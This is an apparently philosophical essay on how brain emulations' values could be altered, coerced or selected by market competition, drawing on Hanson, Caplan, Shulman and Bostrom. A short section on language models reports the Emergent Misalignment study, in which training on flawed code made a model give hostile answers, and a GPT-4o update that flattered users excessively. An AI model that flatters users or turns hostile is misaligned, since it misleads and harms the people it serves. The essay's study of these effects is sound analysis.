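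Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, name the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of this research. Testing emulations would be much easier, because testers could compare altered and unaltered copies from the same saved state. With enough pairs, they could detect changes too small for any relative to notice.

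### Whether skills and values can be changed separately

An owner who only wanted a faster lawyer would prefer an alteration that didn't change her values. Salamon doubts this would be simple, because a brain looks like "spaghetti code", programming so tangled that changing one part can disturb many others. The human evidence suggests that some separation is possible. Citalopram raised the price people put on pain without changing how much the shocks hurt. But it did so for their own pain as well as a stranger's, so it didn't affect concern for others alone.

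Merner and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how much a patient's movement improved and how much the valued characteristics changed. With so few patients, they could have missed a weak correlation. Still, if the benefit and the side effects vary separately, an owner could try many alterations and keep one that raised output without changing the ethical test results. He wouldn't have to understand the brain, but he would have to know which values to test. For example, Pham and colleagues learned that relatives saw less forethought only by including a question about it in their questionnaire.

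Some traits would be easier to remove without loss of skill than others. A good contract lawyer has to recognise a clause that would mislead the other side. Her owner couldn't remove this ability without making her a worse lawyer, but he might be able to remove her reluctance to write such clauses, which would make her more useful to a dishonest client and leave her skill intact.

### Two cases from language models

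Language models provide two limited analogies. They aren't copies of anyone's brain, and developers train them very differently from people. These cases show only that narrow training can have wide side effects in one kind of system. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the examples included a legitimate reason for the flaws, such as a security class. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50%. In a 2025 follow-up, OpenAI researchers found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse the change.

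In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, then withdrew it within days. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and user trials, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI fixed the immediate problem by restoring an earlier version, and the owner of an emulation could likewise restore a saved state.

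### Coercion

Hanson mentions an uglier way to change values quickly, using the equivalent of mind-altering drugs, "or even torture", and rerunning the experiment from the same starting point. He doesn't advocate this, but he thinks someone would probably do it if it worked. A torturer whose threat failed could delete the victim, restart her from before the threat and try another, so she would never learn what to expect. Once a threat worked, he could use it on every copy. Hanson warns that thieves who stole a single copy could run millions more like it and use torture to make them all work without pay.

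The torturer would get work that the emulation would otherwise refuse to do, but he might not change her values. An honest lawyer who lies because she is terrified may still hate lying. Prolonged coercion might change her more deeply, because people's values can adjust to extreme circumstances. She would draft the same dishonest contracts in either case. The difference would appear only after a rescue, when a lawyer who still hated lying would probably stop.

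Coercion would be hard to detect because torturing an emulation needn't leave any physical trace. Saved states might help, since Hanson expects archived copies to help establish what someone knew and intended. He also suggests that short-lived copies of police officers could examine private information and report only the crimes they found. But the police would first have to find the hardware, and a torturer who deleted the relevant states would destroy much of the evidence.

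Hanson suspects that owners wouldn't need such methods, because ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough to supply willing workers. This is reasonable for common skills, since a criminal could scan or hire a dishonest lawyer more easily than he could corrupt an honest one. It's less convincing when only a few people have the skill he needs and all of them refuse.

### Why careful owners might take the risk

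When wages barely cover the cost of running an emulation, the competition that Shulman describes might force an owner to use risky alterations even if he dislikes them.

Suppose an alteration lets each emulated lawyer draft 10% more contracts. Rivals adopt it and make copies until each altered lawyer's wage again just covers her running cost of $10,000 a year. By then the price of a contract has fallen by about 9%. An unaltered lawyer drafts as many contracts as before but earns only $9,091, which is $909 less than her running cost. Unless her owner can pay the difference, he must alter her or shut her down, even if he prefers her as she is.

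Shulman mentions two dangers, insanity and changed values, and owners would have a stronger financial reason to avoid the first. A lawyer who goes mad usually stops drafting contracts, while one who stops caring about pensioners may draft as many as ever. The market would therefore tend to eliminate alterations that damage sanity but leave many that damage only kindness.

Small risks would also add up, even if no single alteration looked reckless. Suppose a lineage went through 35 successive alterations, each of which raised output by 2% and had an independent 2% chance of removing the founder's scruples. Its output would double, but the chance that it kept those scruples would be just under 50%.

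### Saved states and the values they preserve

Shulman proposes countering drift through experience by repeatedly replacing copies with fresh ones from the same saved state, which discards any beliefs or values a copy acquired during its work. This could matter a great deal in a large lineage. Hanson claims that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and he expects an emulation in a lineage of a million to try even harder to be different, including in her values. Without resets, the market could favour copies that had drifted in a profitable direction.

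Resetting a copy erases everything it has learned since its state was saved. Short tasks may not require any new knowledge, but a lawyer has to keep up with the law. Suppose the owner lets one copy study for a month each year, saves her state at the end, and makes all the following year's copies from it. After fifty years, the latest copies will have accumulated fifty months of experience, or a little over four years. Their values will have had much less time to drift than if they had worked continuously. But if something changes the copy's values during her month of study, all the following year's copies will inherit the change.

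Mental ageing could lead owners to restart emulations from much older saved states. Hanson expects emulations to become less flexible with experience, until after a few subjective centuries they can't compete with younger ones and have to retire. Restarting a lineage from the founder's original scan would undo all the drift since the scan, but it would also discard all the training. An owner would be more likely to choose a later state that was still young enough to learn but already included the most profitable changes.

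The owner's choice of saved state also determines which values the resets protect. Salamon says that someone who felt a little different after a while could "reboot from disk", and jokes that Big Brother could use the same method to keep a person's goals the way he wanted them. A programme could preserve a founder's honesty for as long as the file lasted by repeatedly resetting her to the state saved on the day of her scan. But if an owner saved her after training away her scruples, each reset would remove any that had returned.

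## What the resulting population might value

Predictions differ widely about what values the population would eventually settle into if owners kept choosing, training and resetting emulations for profit. Hanson expects hard-working people who are glad to be alive, while Caplan expects docile slaves. Shulman expects superorganisms, and Bostrom warns of workers who feel no joy and might eventually feel nothing at all. All four assume that emulations are copied for profit, but they differ over who decides which minds to copy, what those minds can refuse, and how well anyone understands the brain.

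### Hard-working people who like their lives

According to the publisher's description of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, emulations would reject many of the values we cherish, yet most of them would think it good to be an emulation. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson explains why poverty might hurt them less than it hurts us. They would never need to go hungry, fall ill or live in dirt. Because almost all of them would be poor, few would feel ashamed of having less than their neighbours. They could also look forward to a comfortable retirement once they could no longer compete at work.

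An emulation willing to run slowly could retire cheaply. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines an emulation whose savings would pay for only a tenth of a year at normal speed. If it invested the money at 1% a year and ran a thousand times slower, the interest would cover its costs indefinitely, and it would experience about a week every twenty years. Alexander also describes an emulation that takes a holiday every day and leaves the work to a thousand spurs, who all remember a life of constant holidays.

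Hanson expects these emulations to be recognisably human partly because of their origins. In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that the first scans would destroy the brain, so in a world that bans slavery the first people scanned would be volunteers, mostly high earners at the peak of their careers. He also assumes that the most productive emulations would resemble the most productive people today.

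Working long hours needn't make emulations alien to us. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. He predicts that emulations will work twelve hours a day, which would be 84 hours a week if they worked all seven days.

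Alexander accepts most of this picture but doubts it would last. He expects emulations to lose their sexual desire almost immediately, and employers to use targeted stimulants to stop workers' minds from wandering. If employers also controlled the reward centres in workers' brains, workers might never want to think about anything except their task. He isn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious.

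In the Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that these changes would remove useful traits. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love can help people form the relationships their work depends on. He thinks adapting human habits would make more sense than removing them. This argument is convincing for managers and anyone else with a long career, but weaker for a spur that drafts contracts for an hour and then ends, because it has no time to make use of a friendship. Still, the spur would keep these traits if its owner couldn't remove them without damaging something else.

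If his main assumptions hold, Hanson expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations.

### Docile slaves

Caplan thinks a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". He argues that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Their makers would choose whose brain to copy and what the copies woke up to, and self-interest would lead them to choose someone docile. An owner could then run a few dozen copies with their lives at stake, see how much they produced, and threaten every later copy with horrible pain for producing less. Caplan expects this control to last, because kind treatment would cost more and more as the economy grew, and docile minds would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

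In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson infers that the emulations Caplan imagines would be upset only by disappointing their masters, would form groups only on command, and would never disagree with one another.

In his reply to Hanson, Caplan says that slave-owners often had to offer rewards as well as threats because they didn't know how much each slave could produce. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have had to kill 90% of his slaves. But an owner of identical copies could learn by testing them how much they could produce. He could then demand an amount that all of them could just manage, and would rarely have to carry out the threat.

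Caplan argues that terror can motivate difficult work, citing the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists feared execution if they failed. Hanson objects that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work and don't motivate the world's most productive people. Caplan replies that the research behind this objection is about workers who were free to quit. That criticism is fair, but one weapons programme can't show what would motivate most emulations, and its scientists may have had other reasons to work hard.

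Hanson reads the history of slavery differently, arguing in *The Future of Slavery* that owners relied on pain and close control mainly for simple tasks, such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs were more likely to make their own decisions, suffer less punishment and keep some of what they earned. He expects most emulated work to be complex, and thinks that putting an emulation in debt would usually serve an employer about as well as owning it. However, Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, warns that Hanson reviewed the literature too quickly and that some of his statements are wrong, so it would be unwise to rely much on this history.

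Supervision could also be difficult. A commenter on Caplan's post estimates that a human owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them unsupervised for three or four subjective years at a time. The owner could put emulated overseers in charge, but they would cost money. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that if emulations earn only 0.1% more than their running cost, spending another 0.1% on supervision would use up the whole profit. In the lawyer example, the owner would have $10 a year to supervise each slave.

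It is also uncertain whether owners would want docile minds. Hanson found no data on how buyers valued docility in slaves. He reports that personality researchers treat docility as part of passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. But he reports that buyers in the American South valued a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away, which comes close to valuing docility.

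The founders' expectations would offer some protection at first. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that if the first scans are destructive, the founders must either see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or be killed against their will. However, he concedes elsewhere that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every job for which slavery was efficient. Caplan's prediction therefore depends heavily on whether emulations have legal rights. His claim that emulations would have almost no personality is weaker, since he cites no research showing that such people are the most productive.

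### Superorganisms

Members of Shulman's superorganisms would accept deletion for the sake of the group's shared aims, without needing to be threatened. Some might accept it because they agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological connection to a future person, which a copy could provide. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might agree to be replaced by another emulation who would do more good.

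This willingness would be valuable because the most productive ways to copy and train emulations involve deleting enormous numbers of them. Emulations that cared mainly about themselves would prefer to escape.

Shared aims could also prevent unlicensed copying. In an invented example, a company spends $50 million training an emulated lawyer who does 20% more work than her rivals. At current contract prices, each copy of her earns $12,000 a year and costs $10,000 to run. If she copies herself as often as she can, the price falls until each copy earns only $10,000, and the company never recovers its investment. Shulman thinks patents and copyrights could help but would raise great practical and ethical difficulties. Members of a superorganism could instead choose to stop at 25,000 copies. If that were few enough to keep the price up, each copy would earn $2,000 more than she costs to run, and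 together they would earn back the $50 million in a year without having to enforce a patent or copyright.

Shulman's starkest example is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever attacks first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. A 90% chance of death would horrify people who care about their own survival. But a superorganism could use the spoils to build new hardware and replace its lost members, so by its own standards the war would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions.

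Competition between countries could spread superorganisms even if most governments disliked them. Shulman suggests that economies might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon dominate the others militarily. Other governments might then drop their restrictions to keep up.

The war example works only if enough saved states survive the retaliation. If they do, self-concerned emulations with good backups might also see the attack as a loss of recent memories, and be more willing to fight than we are.

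In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that so much value sharing would be worthwhile. He observes that teams and firms often enforce loyalty, but nations and species achieve much less of it. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things. Detecting and correcting every difference could take a lot of resources. Even identical values don't guarantee coordination, since two parents who want the same thing for their daughter can each assume that the other is collecting her from school.

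He also argues that a superorganism that kept restarting everyone from one saved state would innovate less. Suppose three copies of a lawyer specialise for years, one each in tax, patents and shipping. Each produces 100 units of work in her own field, and nobody knows how to merge their minds. If the best all-round copy produces 80 units in any of the three fields, a lineage that replaces the specialists with copies of her loses a fifth of their output. It could keep three saved states instead, but those three minds would have had years to develop different values.

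Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its expenses. This would favour emulations who accepted such terms peacefully, but they wouldn't need to be devoted to a group. Emulations would need property law anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same law within a lineage would cost little more.

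He concedes that if every worker in some range of jobs were a copy of the same highly trained emulation, those workers would share values more easily and coordinate a little better. Groups with shared values might therefore be somewhat larger than today's, but he sees no reason to expect them to span a civilisation.

Hanson's reply is strongest for ordinary business, where courts can enforce agreements. It does less to answer the war example, since no court can make a hostile country keep a promise. Even within a lineage, a copy who agreed by contract to end after a few days may look for a way out as the time approaches. Employers would then prefer emulations who felt no dread, and over many rounds of copying that preference could produce some of the indifference to death that Shulman predicts.

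### Workers without joy, then without consciousness

Bostrom describes a scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, that competition could produce even if nobody were enslaved. Emulations remain conscious but do only intense, repetitive work, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The inclinations that lead us to enjoy humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenthood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help an emulation pay its running costs.

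Bostrom's other scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, begins when researchers learn to isolate parts of uploaded minds and connect them to those of others. An emulation stops doing its own arithmetic because it can buy it from a specialist company. It then hires a language module, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and makes its decisions. Modules that follow a common standard cooperate more easily and earn more, so competition encourages standardisation. He compares emulations that prefer to keep their whole minds to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables. More efficient competitors would gradually displace them.

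The result could be a rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom observes that we don't usually think a corporation has a consciousness of its own, beyond that of its members, or that a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain harms that part. A network of modules might be like the corporation, and each module like the piece of brain. He objects to such a world because no being in it would have any welfare, not because machines would have replaced biological humans. He thinks a mind on silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons.

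Alexander describes how such an economy could keep growing without anyone ever enjoying what it produces. A battery company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms lend it money, and it sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

Bostrom doesn't predict that this will happen. If modules work well only alongside the others they have adapted to, a complete, human-sized mind could remain the most efficient unit. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident that it would, because our minds evolved under limits that wouldn't apply to software, such as the inability to copy one part of a brain at will.

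Splitting minds into modules would also require much more knowledge of the brain than Hanson assumes. Bostrom's unconscious economy might therefore come after Hanson's era of emulations. Alexander reports that Hanson expects that era to last only a year or two of calendar time.

### Whether showing off would preserve art and play

Art and play might survive, even if they seem useless, if emulations needed them to impress one another. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal of fitness. The tail is such a burden that only a fit bird can carry one, so peahens can rely on it when they choose a mate. Dancing, joking and writing poetry may likewise advertise human qualities that are hard to observe directly.

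Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but emulations could reproduce without them. Auditors could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, much as professional lenders today trust bank statements more than Rolex watches. And some costly displays aren't worth preserving. His examples include the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed wealth, and macho posturing that leads to gang violence.

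The point about auditors applies especially to emulations, because an employer could run a trial copy of a poet for an afternoon instead of judging her intelligence from her poems. If Hanson is right about breaks, play has a better chance of surviving. A joke that relaxes a tired team can be worth the time it takes even if it impresses nobody. But the need for breaks would protect only as much play as the work required, and it's hard to see how it would protect parenthood.

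### Three kinds of ethical loss

These populations would disturb most people today, but for different reasons. Emulations might treat others worse than their founders would have, by cheating, hurting or neglecting them. The emulations' own lives might go badly. Or they might live well and harm nobody, but want things that seem strange to us.

These losses can occur separately. A lineage of nurses could be kind but so exhausted that their lives were miserable, and a lineage of swindlers could enjoy life despite having terrible characters. A lineage that loved spreadsheets and had no interest in music would be unlike most of us, but nobody would have grounds to complain about it.

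Ethical selection mainly guards against worse treatment of others. It doesn't give the founders' copies decent lives, and an unselfish founder may even be easier to exploit. All of the predicted populations would have values unlike ours, but they differ on the other two counts:

| Population | Would they treat others worse? | Would their own lives go badly? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working people | Perhaps, if they cared less about outsiders | Disputed |
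| Docile slaves | Whenever their owners ordered it | Yes, if they are conscious |
| Superorganisms | Depends on the group's aims | Depends on whether deletion harms a copy |
| Joyless workers | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Unconscious modules | Possibly, if anyone is left to harm | They would have no welfare at all |

Whether a population of docile slaves would be a good outcome depends almost entirely on whether they are conscious. Caplan doesn't think emulations would be, so he calls his prediction a great outcome. Humans would be fabulously rich and safe, and emulations would feel no pain. If he is wrong about consciousness, billions of emulated people might live in terror. Even if he is right, slaves who obeyed every order would treat outsiders as well or as badly as their owners wanted. The founder's character would hardly matter, and nobody would have screened the owners for good character.

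An economy of unconscious modules is harder to judge because it might contain no victims. Someone who thinks ethics is only about how we treat existing people might find nothing wrong with it, if the last conscious minds died peacefully. Bostrom calls it a catastrophe because its wealth and technology would benefit nobody.

### A contented worker who refuses no order

Suppose an emulated lawyer loves drafting contracts, wants to do nothing else and has never refused an instruction. If she is as happy as she seems, her life isn't going badly, however odd it looks to us.

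Testers would still need to check whether the emulated lawyer was happy. *Superintelligence 18* lists several reasons why emulations might or might not enjoy constant work. Employers would probably select people who like working, and emulations would be free of injuries, but it isn't clear that happiness makes people work harder. In a gloomier comment published by Overcoming Bias, a reader argues that competition would favour minds who would rather endure almost anything than die, so emulations might judge their lives worth living when they were only slightly better than suicide. Testers could learn more by giving a copy of the lawyer a free week off and seeing whether she went back to her contracts.

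It also matters how an emulated worker came to be content. If she already lived this way before her scan, copying her adds more happy people and takes nothing from anyone. Alexander admits that, on utilitarian grounds, it is hard to object to a world of people who are really happy to work eighteen hours a day. But if she was a lawyer who loved painting, and an owner altered her so that she no longer missed it, she has lost something, even if she is now just as content.

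None of this helps the people on the other side of her contracts. If 100,000 copies of her each draft 200 contracts a year, and 5% of those contracts cheat somebody (these figures are also invented), the copies will produce a million dishonest contracts a year, however contented they are. An equally contented lawyer who refused those jobs would produce none. The ethical loss comes from her obedience, and her contentment neither causes nor excuses it.

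A commenter on Caplan's post suggests that copying people who enjoy servitude would solve the moral problem of creating a race of slaves. It might solve the problem of the slaves' welfare, but their masters could still order them to hurt other people.

### A lineage that doesn't mind deletion

With 10,000 days of computing time, a lineage could run one emulation for about 27 years or 10,000 copies for a day each. Both options could contain the same number of pleasant hours, so if welfare is just the sum of pleasant experiences, the short lives needn't involve any loss. But if a good life includes finishing a book or watching a friendship deepen, the loss is large, because no copy gets past its first day. Members of a superorganism might reply that they only care whether the lineage finishes the book, and it will.

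Even if deletion is death, people can choose to die for something they believe in. A good test is what the lineage does when a member changes her mind. If it keeps her running, or at least saves her state so somebody can restart her later, its members are making choices about their own lives. If it deletes her when she asks to continue, most of us would call that killing. The contracts Hanson describes would apparently allow this once her money ran out, because she would have agreed to it before she existed as a separate copy.

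People outside the lineage may never have agreed to die. In Shulman's war example, the members of the superorganism accept their own deaths, but its attack also wipes out a population of individuals who wanted to live. Indifference to its own deletion would be a strange value for a lineage to hold, but the lineage would be extremely dangerous if it were equally indifferent to everyone else's life.

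### Whether to disown such descendants

Hanson thinks people are too quick to reject futures like these. In *On Disowning Descendants* (Overcoming Bias), he compares them to parents who disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. Such parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or just an opinion they picked up in support of something deeper. Foragers often despised how their farming neighbours lived, and farmers often despised industrial life, but we would want both to look closely at our lives before disowning us.

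He asks us to do the same for emulations by finding out what they enjoy, what makes them proud and what they would criticise about us. He adds that an era of emulations might contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living. If we still want to disown them after looking closely, he "cannot confidently say" that we are wrong.

This is good advice about values that are merely strange. It would help someone who instantly disliked the lineage that loves spreadsheets, and it might lead some people to reconsider their views about deletion.

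In a reply on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander complains that people who say they would accept any future values usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He points out that the society in *Brave New World* has plenty of food and full employment, yet we still recognise it as a dystopia. He grants that his own values may be provincial and arbitrary, but isn't sure that this is a reason to stop defending them.

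Another reply is that selection can produce approval. Suppose lenders ask 1,000 candidates whether they would be content to work for their running cost and end every evening. Ten say yes, and the lenders make 100,000 copies of each. A survey of the resulting million emulations would find unanimous approval, although 99% of the original candidates had said no. The survey would be decent evidence that these people enjoyed their lives, but very poor evidence that the life was good for people in general or that nothing valuable had been lost. As Bostrom says, a plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than mammals, but that wouldn't make the outcome good.

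Hanson could fairly answer that evolution and history produced our preferences too, so our disgust is no better evidence than the emulations' contentment. Complaints about worse treatment are harder to dismiss, because many would come from people who weren't selected for their willingness to approve. For example, a pensioner who loses her savings to a dishonest contract still has a grievance, even if emulated lawyers are happy with their work.

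## Whether ethical emulations could compete and stay ethical

Docile slaves and joyless workers would take over only if their lineages outgrew more scrupulous ones, which might not happen. An ethical lineage could have such a long head start that no rival catches up, or enough money to cover the cost of its scruples. It could also behave like its rivals while the competition lasts and do good afterwards. None of these possibilities would require a new law. The numbers in the examples are again invented.

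### A head start for the first founders

Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen founders might fill almost every kind of job. This could happen if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or if hardware were so cheap that even the first emulations ran very fast. By the time a second group of founders was scanned, the first group might have lifetimes of experience, lower costs and a record employers could check.

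If an ethical programme had chosen those few dozen people, its choice could last a long time. Reputation would help, because a client who had dealt with one copy of an honest lawyer would know a good deal about the other 99,999. A delay in scanning might also help. Hanson expects hardware to keep getting cheaper in the meantime, which would increase the first founders' advantage. If human emulation is still a few decades away, as the Allen Institute estimates, those founders could have a very long lead.

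But a head start protects whoever has it. Hanson suggests in a footnote that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, people who arranged to be frozen after death, because permission to dissect their brains might be easier to get. Nobody would have tested their honesty. A programme that spent two years screening its candidates could also lose the race to one that scanned the first volunteers. Even if the careful programme won, at the error rates in the earlier screening example, a group of 36 founders would have about a 20% chance of including someone who would misuse power, and that person would have the same head start as the rest.

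The lead would also shrink as newcomers learned. Suppose experience lets the first lawyers do 20% more work than a newcomer, and they refuse 5% of their jobs. They still earn 14% more than a newcomer who takes every job, so lenders prefer them. If the skill gap halves every ten years, they will lose this earnings advantage after about 19 years.

The advantage an emulation gains from experience may be limited. Hanson says that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, emulations might go mad or find it increasingly hard to learn. If the limit were 200 years, a newcomer running 260 times faster than a human could reach it in about nine months, and at $10,000 per subjective year, her education would cost $2 million. She would probably take longer, because Hanson expects people to learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, who may not run as fast.

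An expensive scan wouldn't keep newcomers out of a large occupation either. If scanning a less scrupulous lawyer cost $50 million, and each copy of her earned $500 a year more than a copy of an ethical lawyer, the extra earnings from 100,000 copies would pay for the scan in a year.

A more serious threat could come from inside the lineage. An owner who wears down the scruples of one of the early lawyers gets a worker with all her experience and reputation, without having to scan anybody. She earns about 5% more than the other copies from her first day. The lineage's head start doesn't slow her down, and it keeps out newcomers who might have competed with her. Hanson predicts whose copies would fill the jobs, but he doesn't claim that they would keep their founders' ethics.

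### Living off capital

An emulation with investments doesn't have to please an employer. As in the break-even example, $10,000 invested at 5% covers the $500 a year that a lawyer on subsistence wages loses by refusing 5% of her work. With $200,000 invested at the same rate, she wouldn't have to work.

An early lineage could try to save this money before wages fell. When lawyers earn $50,000 a year, each emulated lawyer brings in $40,000 more than she costs to run, so five years of her surplus would support one copy for good. But wages might not stay that high for five months, and the lineage can't spend its savings on new copies while its rivals are filling the profession with theirs.

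Investments might also earn far more than 5%. Hanson expects interest rates to rise as emulations get faster, if faster minds also get rich faster. At 50% a year, $1,000 would cover the lawyer's shortfall. Hanson thinks someone who uploaded and resisted copying could stop working, keep getting richer and become effectively immortal. But he tells people who don't want to be highly copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

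To see how a lineage could be both competitive and ethical, suppose an ethical lineage and a rival each start with $1 billion and earn 10% a year. The rival reinvests everything. The ethical lineage spends two percentage points of that return on its principles, perhaps by supporting copies who refuse harmful work, so its fortune grows by only 8% a year.

| Years | Ethical lineage | Rival | Ethical share of the total |
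|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| 25 | $6.8 billion | $10.8 billion | 39% |
| 50 | $47 billion | $117 billion | 29% |
| 100 | $2.2 trillion | $13.8 trillion | 14% |

After a century, the ethical lineage is 2,200 times richer than when it started. Its members could keep living by their principles indefinitely, but they would have much less influence over the rest of the economy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, points out that markets respond to what people want in proportion to their wealth. If the rival wanted dishonest contracts, it could hire six times as many lawyers as the ethical lineage.

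The outcome depends on how much each lineage spends, so a rival with expensive tastes would be less of a threat. If it spent two percentage points a year on palaces and parties, the shares would stay equal. A founder who wanted little for herself might even pull ahead. This advantage probably wouldn't last, because selection would favour rivals that didn't spend on luxuries.

The ethical lineage would also have to keep its wealth. Bostrom worries that fitter but less worthwhile agents might rob the others, either openly or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws. Either side could rob the other, but he expects wealth to flow, on balance, towards the more productive side.

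He describes how some members of the weaker side might survive an open war over resources. If minds could prove they had permanently joined an alliance, the alliances would bargain for members. Some of the agents he hopes to preserve would make favourable deals that the eventual winners could never break. He considers this a wasteful and risky way to reach a peace that people could arrange directly.

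Wealth might be easier to defend in space. One reader, in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, puts the chance at perhaps 80% that whoever reaches resources first could defend them with little effort, because attackers would have to send so much so far. The reader concedes that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. If the reader is right about defence, arriving early and owning resources would reinforce each other.

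This all assumes that an emulation can own property. If the law treats her as software, her savings belong to her owner. A charity could hold the money for her, and outside donors could add to it. For example, 20,000 copies who each fell $500 a year short would need $10 million a year, or $10 each from a million admirers. But each admirer's $10 would cover only a fiftieth of one copy's shortfall, so each would be tempted to let the others pay. Bostrom expects this free-rider problem to leave worthwhile minds short of support even if everyone wanted them to exist.

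### Saving now and doing good later

A lineage that spends nothing on its principles for now needn't fall behind. It can work the same hours as its rivals, live as cheaply and reinvest as much, then use the money for good when the competition is over. Carlsmith discusses this idea as the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds roughly that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources and differ only in how they finally use those resources. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that the second player has no winning strategy because the first player could steal it.

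An ethical lineage could have far more to spend on its principles if it waited. In the example above, it spends about $550 billion on them over the century and still has $2.2 trillion. If it had spent nothing and grown at 10%, it would have $13.8 trillion, five times the spending and remaining fortune combined.

Even poor emulations might keep good intentions this way. In the Overcoming Bias post *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson separates what we want from what we must accommodate, and says he could predict a lot about emulations without knowing what they want, because they would be poor. If so, a lawyer who wants to cure blindness would draft the same contracts, for the same pay, as one who wants to buy a yacht. Lenders would have no reason to prefer either, and the market couldn't select against the kinder lawyer.

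The plan requires the competition to end eventually, and colonising space might end it. Probes that would build happy communities at their destinations need to carry only a few more instructions than probes designed purely to spread, so they could travel almost as fast. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies out of reach, so a slightly faster rival would run out of new territory before its advantage grew large.

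The result depends on the size of the handicap and how long the competition lasts. Suppose two lineages start out equal in size. If one grows 0.01% more slowly in each copying round, it will still make up over 47% of the population after 1,000 rounds. If it grows 1% more slowly, it will make up less than 0.01%.

On Earth, it is less clear what would end the competition. Bostrom warns that some agents might survive only by keeping their better inclinations "perpetually suppressed". He adds that powers expecting to lose ground may cut back on the activities they value before anyone overtakes them. Very early on, a lineage could therefore give up everything it cared about, always meaning to return to it, and never find a safe moment to do so.

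Some rivals might also have nothing they want to spend their resources on. Carlsmith describes "locust" agents that want power and growth for their own sake. The patient lineage would fall behind them as soon as it started to spend. He grants that picking a rival with exactly this property is a bit of a cheat, since such agents may never arise. But among emulations they needn't be very exotic, since a founder who wanted her lineage to be as large as possible, and who invested sensibly, would behave in much the same way.

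Another reader of the talk has more sympathy for the locusts and isn't convinced that all value will disappear unless we freeze human values forever. This reader suspects that the right amount of competition in the long run is much higher than most people find comfortable. That might be true of competition from strange but harmless lineages, but it offers little reassurance to people whom a growing lineage would cheat.

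### Duties that can't wait

A lawyer who wants to cure blindness can give her money to a hospital in a hundred years instead of today. But if a client asks her to draft a contract that cheats a pensioner, she can't postpone refusing. Much of good character likewise consists of telling the truth, keeping promises and refusing harmful orders when the occasion arises, so an emulation who postpones these things has failed to do them.

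Carlsmith notes that the strategy-stealing assumption comes from a tradition that judges actions mostly by their results, and he gives moral rules about how to act as an example of values that might put an agent at a disadvantage. One of his readers suggests that people disagree about the assumption because they use "values" to mean either the strategies by which an agent survives and spreads, or goals that may have nothing to do with survival. Patience can protect such goals, but it can't protect a habit of refusing profitable work, because the market selects against the habit itself.

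A lawyer who cared only about results might reply that she will repay her victims later. Suppose the $500 a year she gives up comes from refusing ten contracts, each of which would pay her $50 and cheat someone out of $1,000. If she drafts them and invests the money at 10% a year, each $50 will grow to $1,000 in about 31 years, and she can then repay the person she cheated.

By then, the pensioner may be dead. Even if he is alive, $1,000 may not be enough. Had he kept the money and invested it at the same rate, he would now have about $20,000, and her savings would never catch up with what she owes him. The plan works only if she earns a much better return than her victims could, or if she thinks that helping other people cancels the debt.

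A lineage can't always postpone treating its own copies decently, either. A spur that ends this evening won't benefit from a holiday her lineage plans to take next century.

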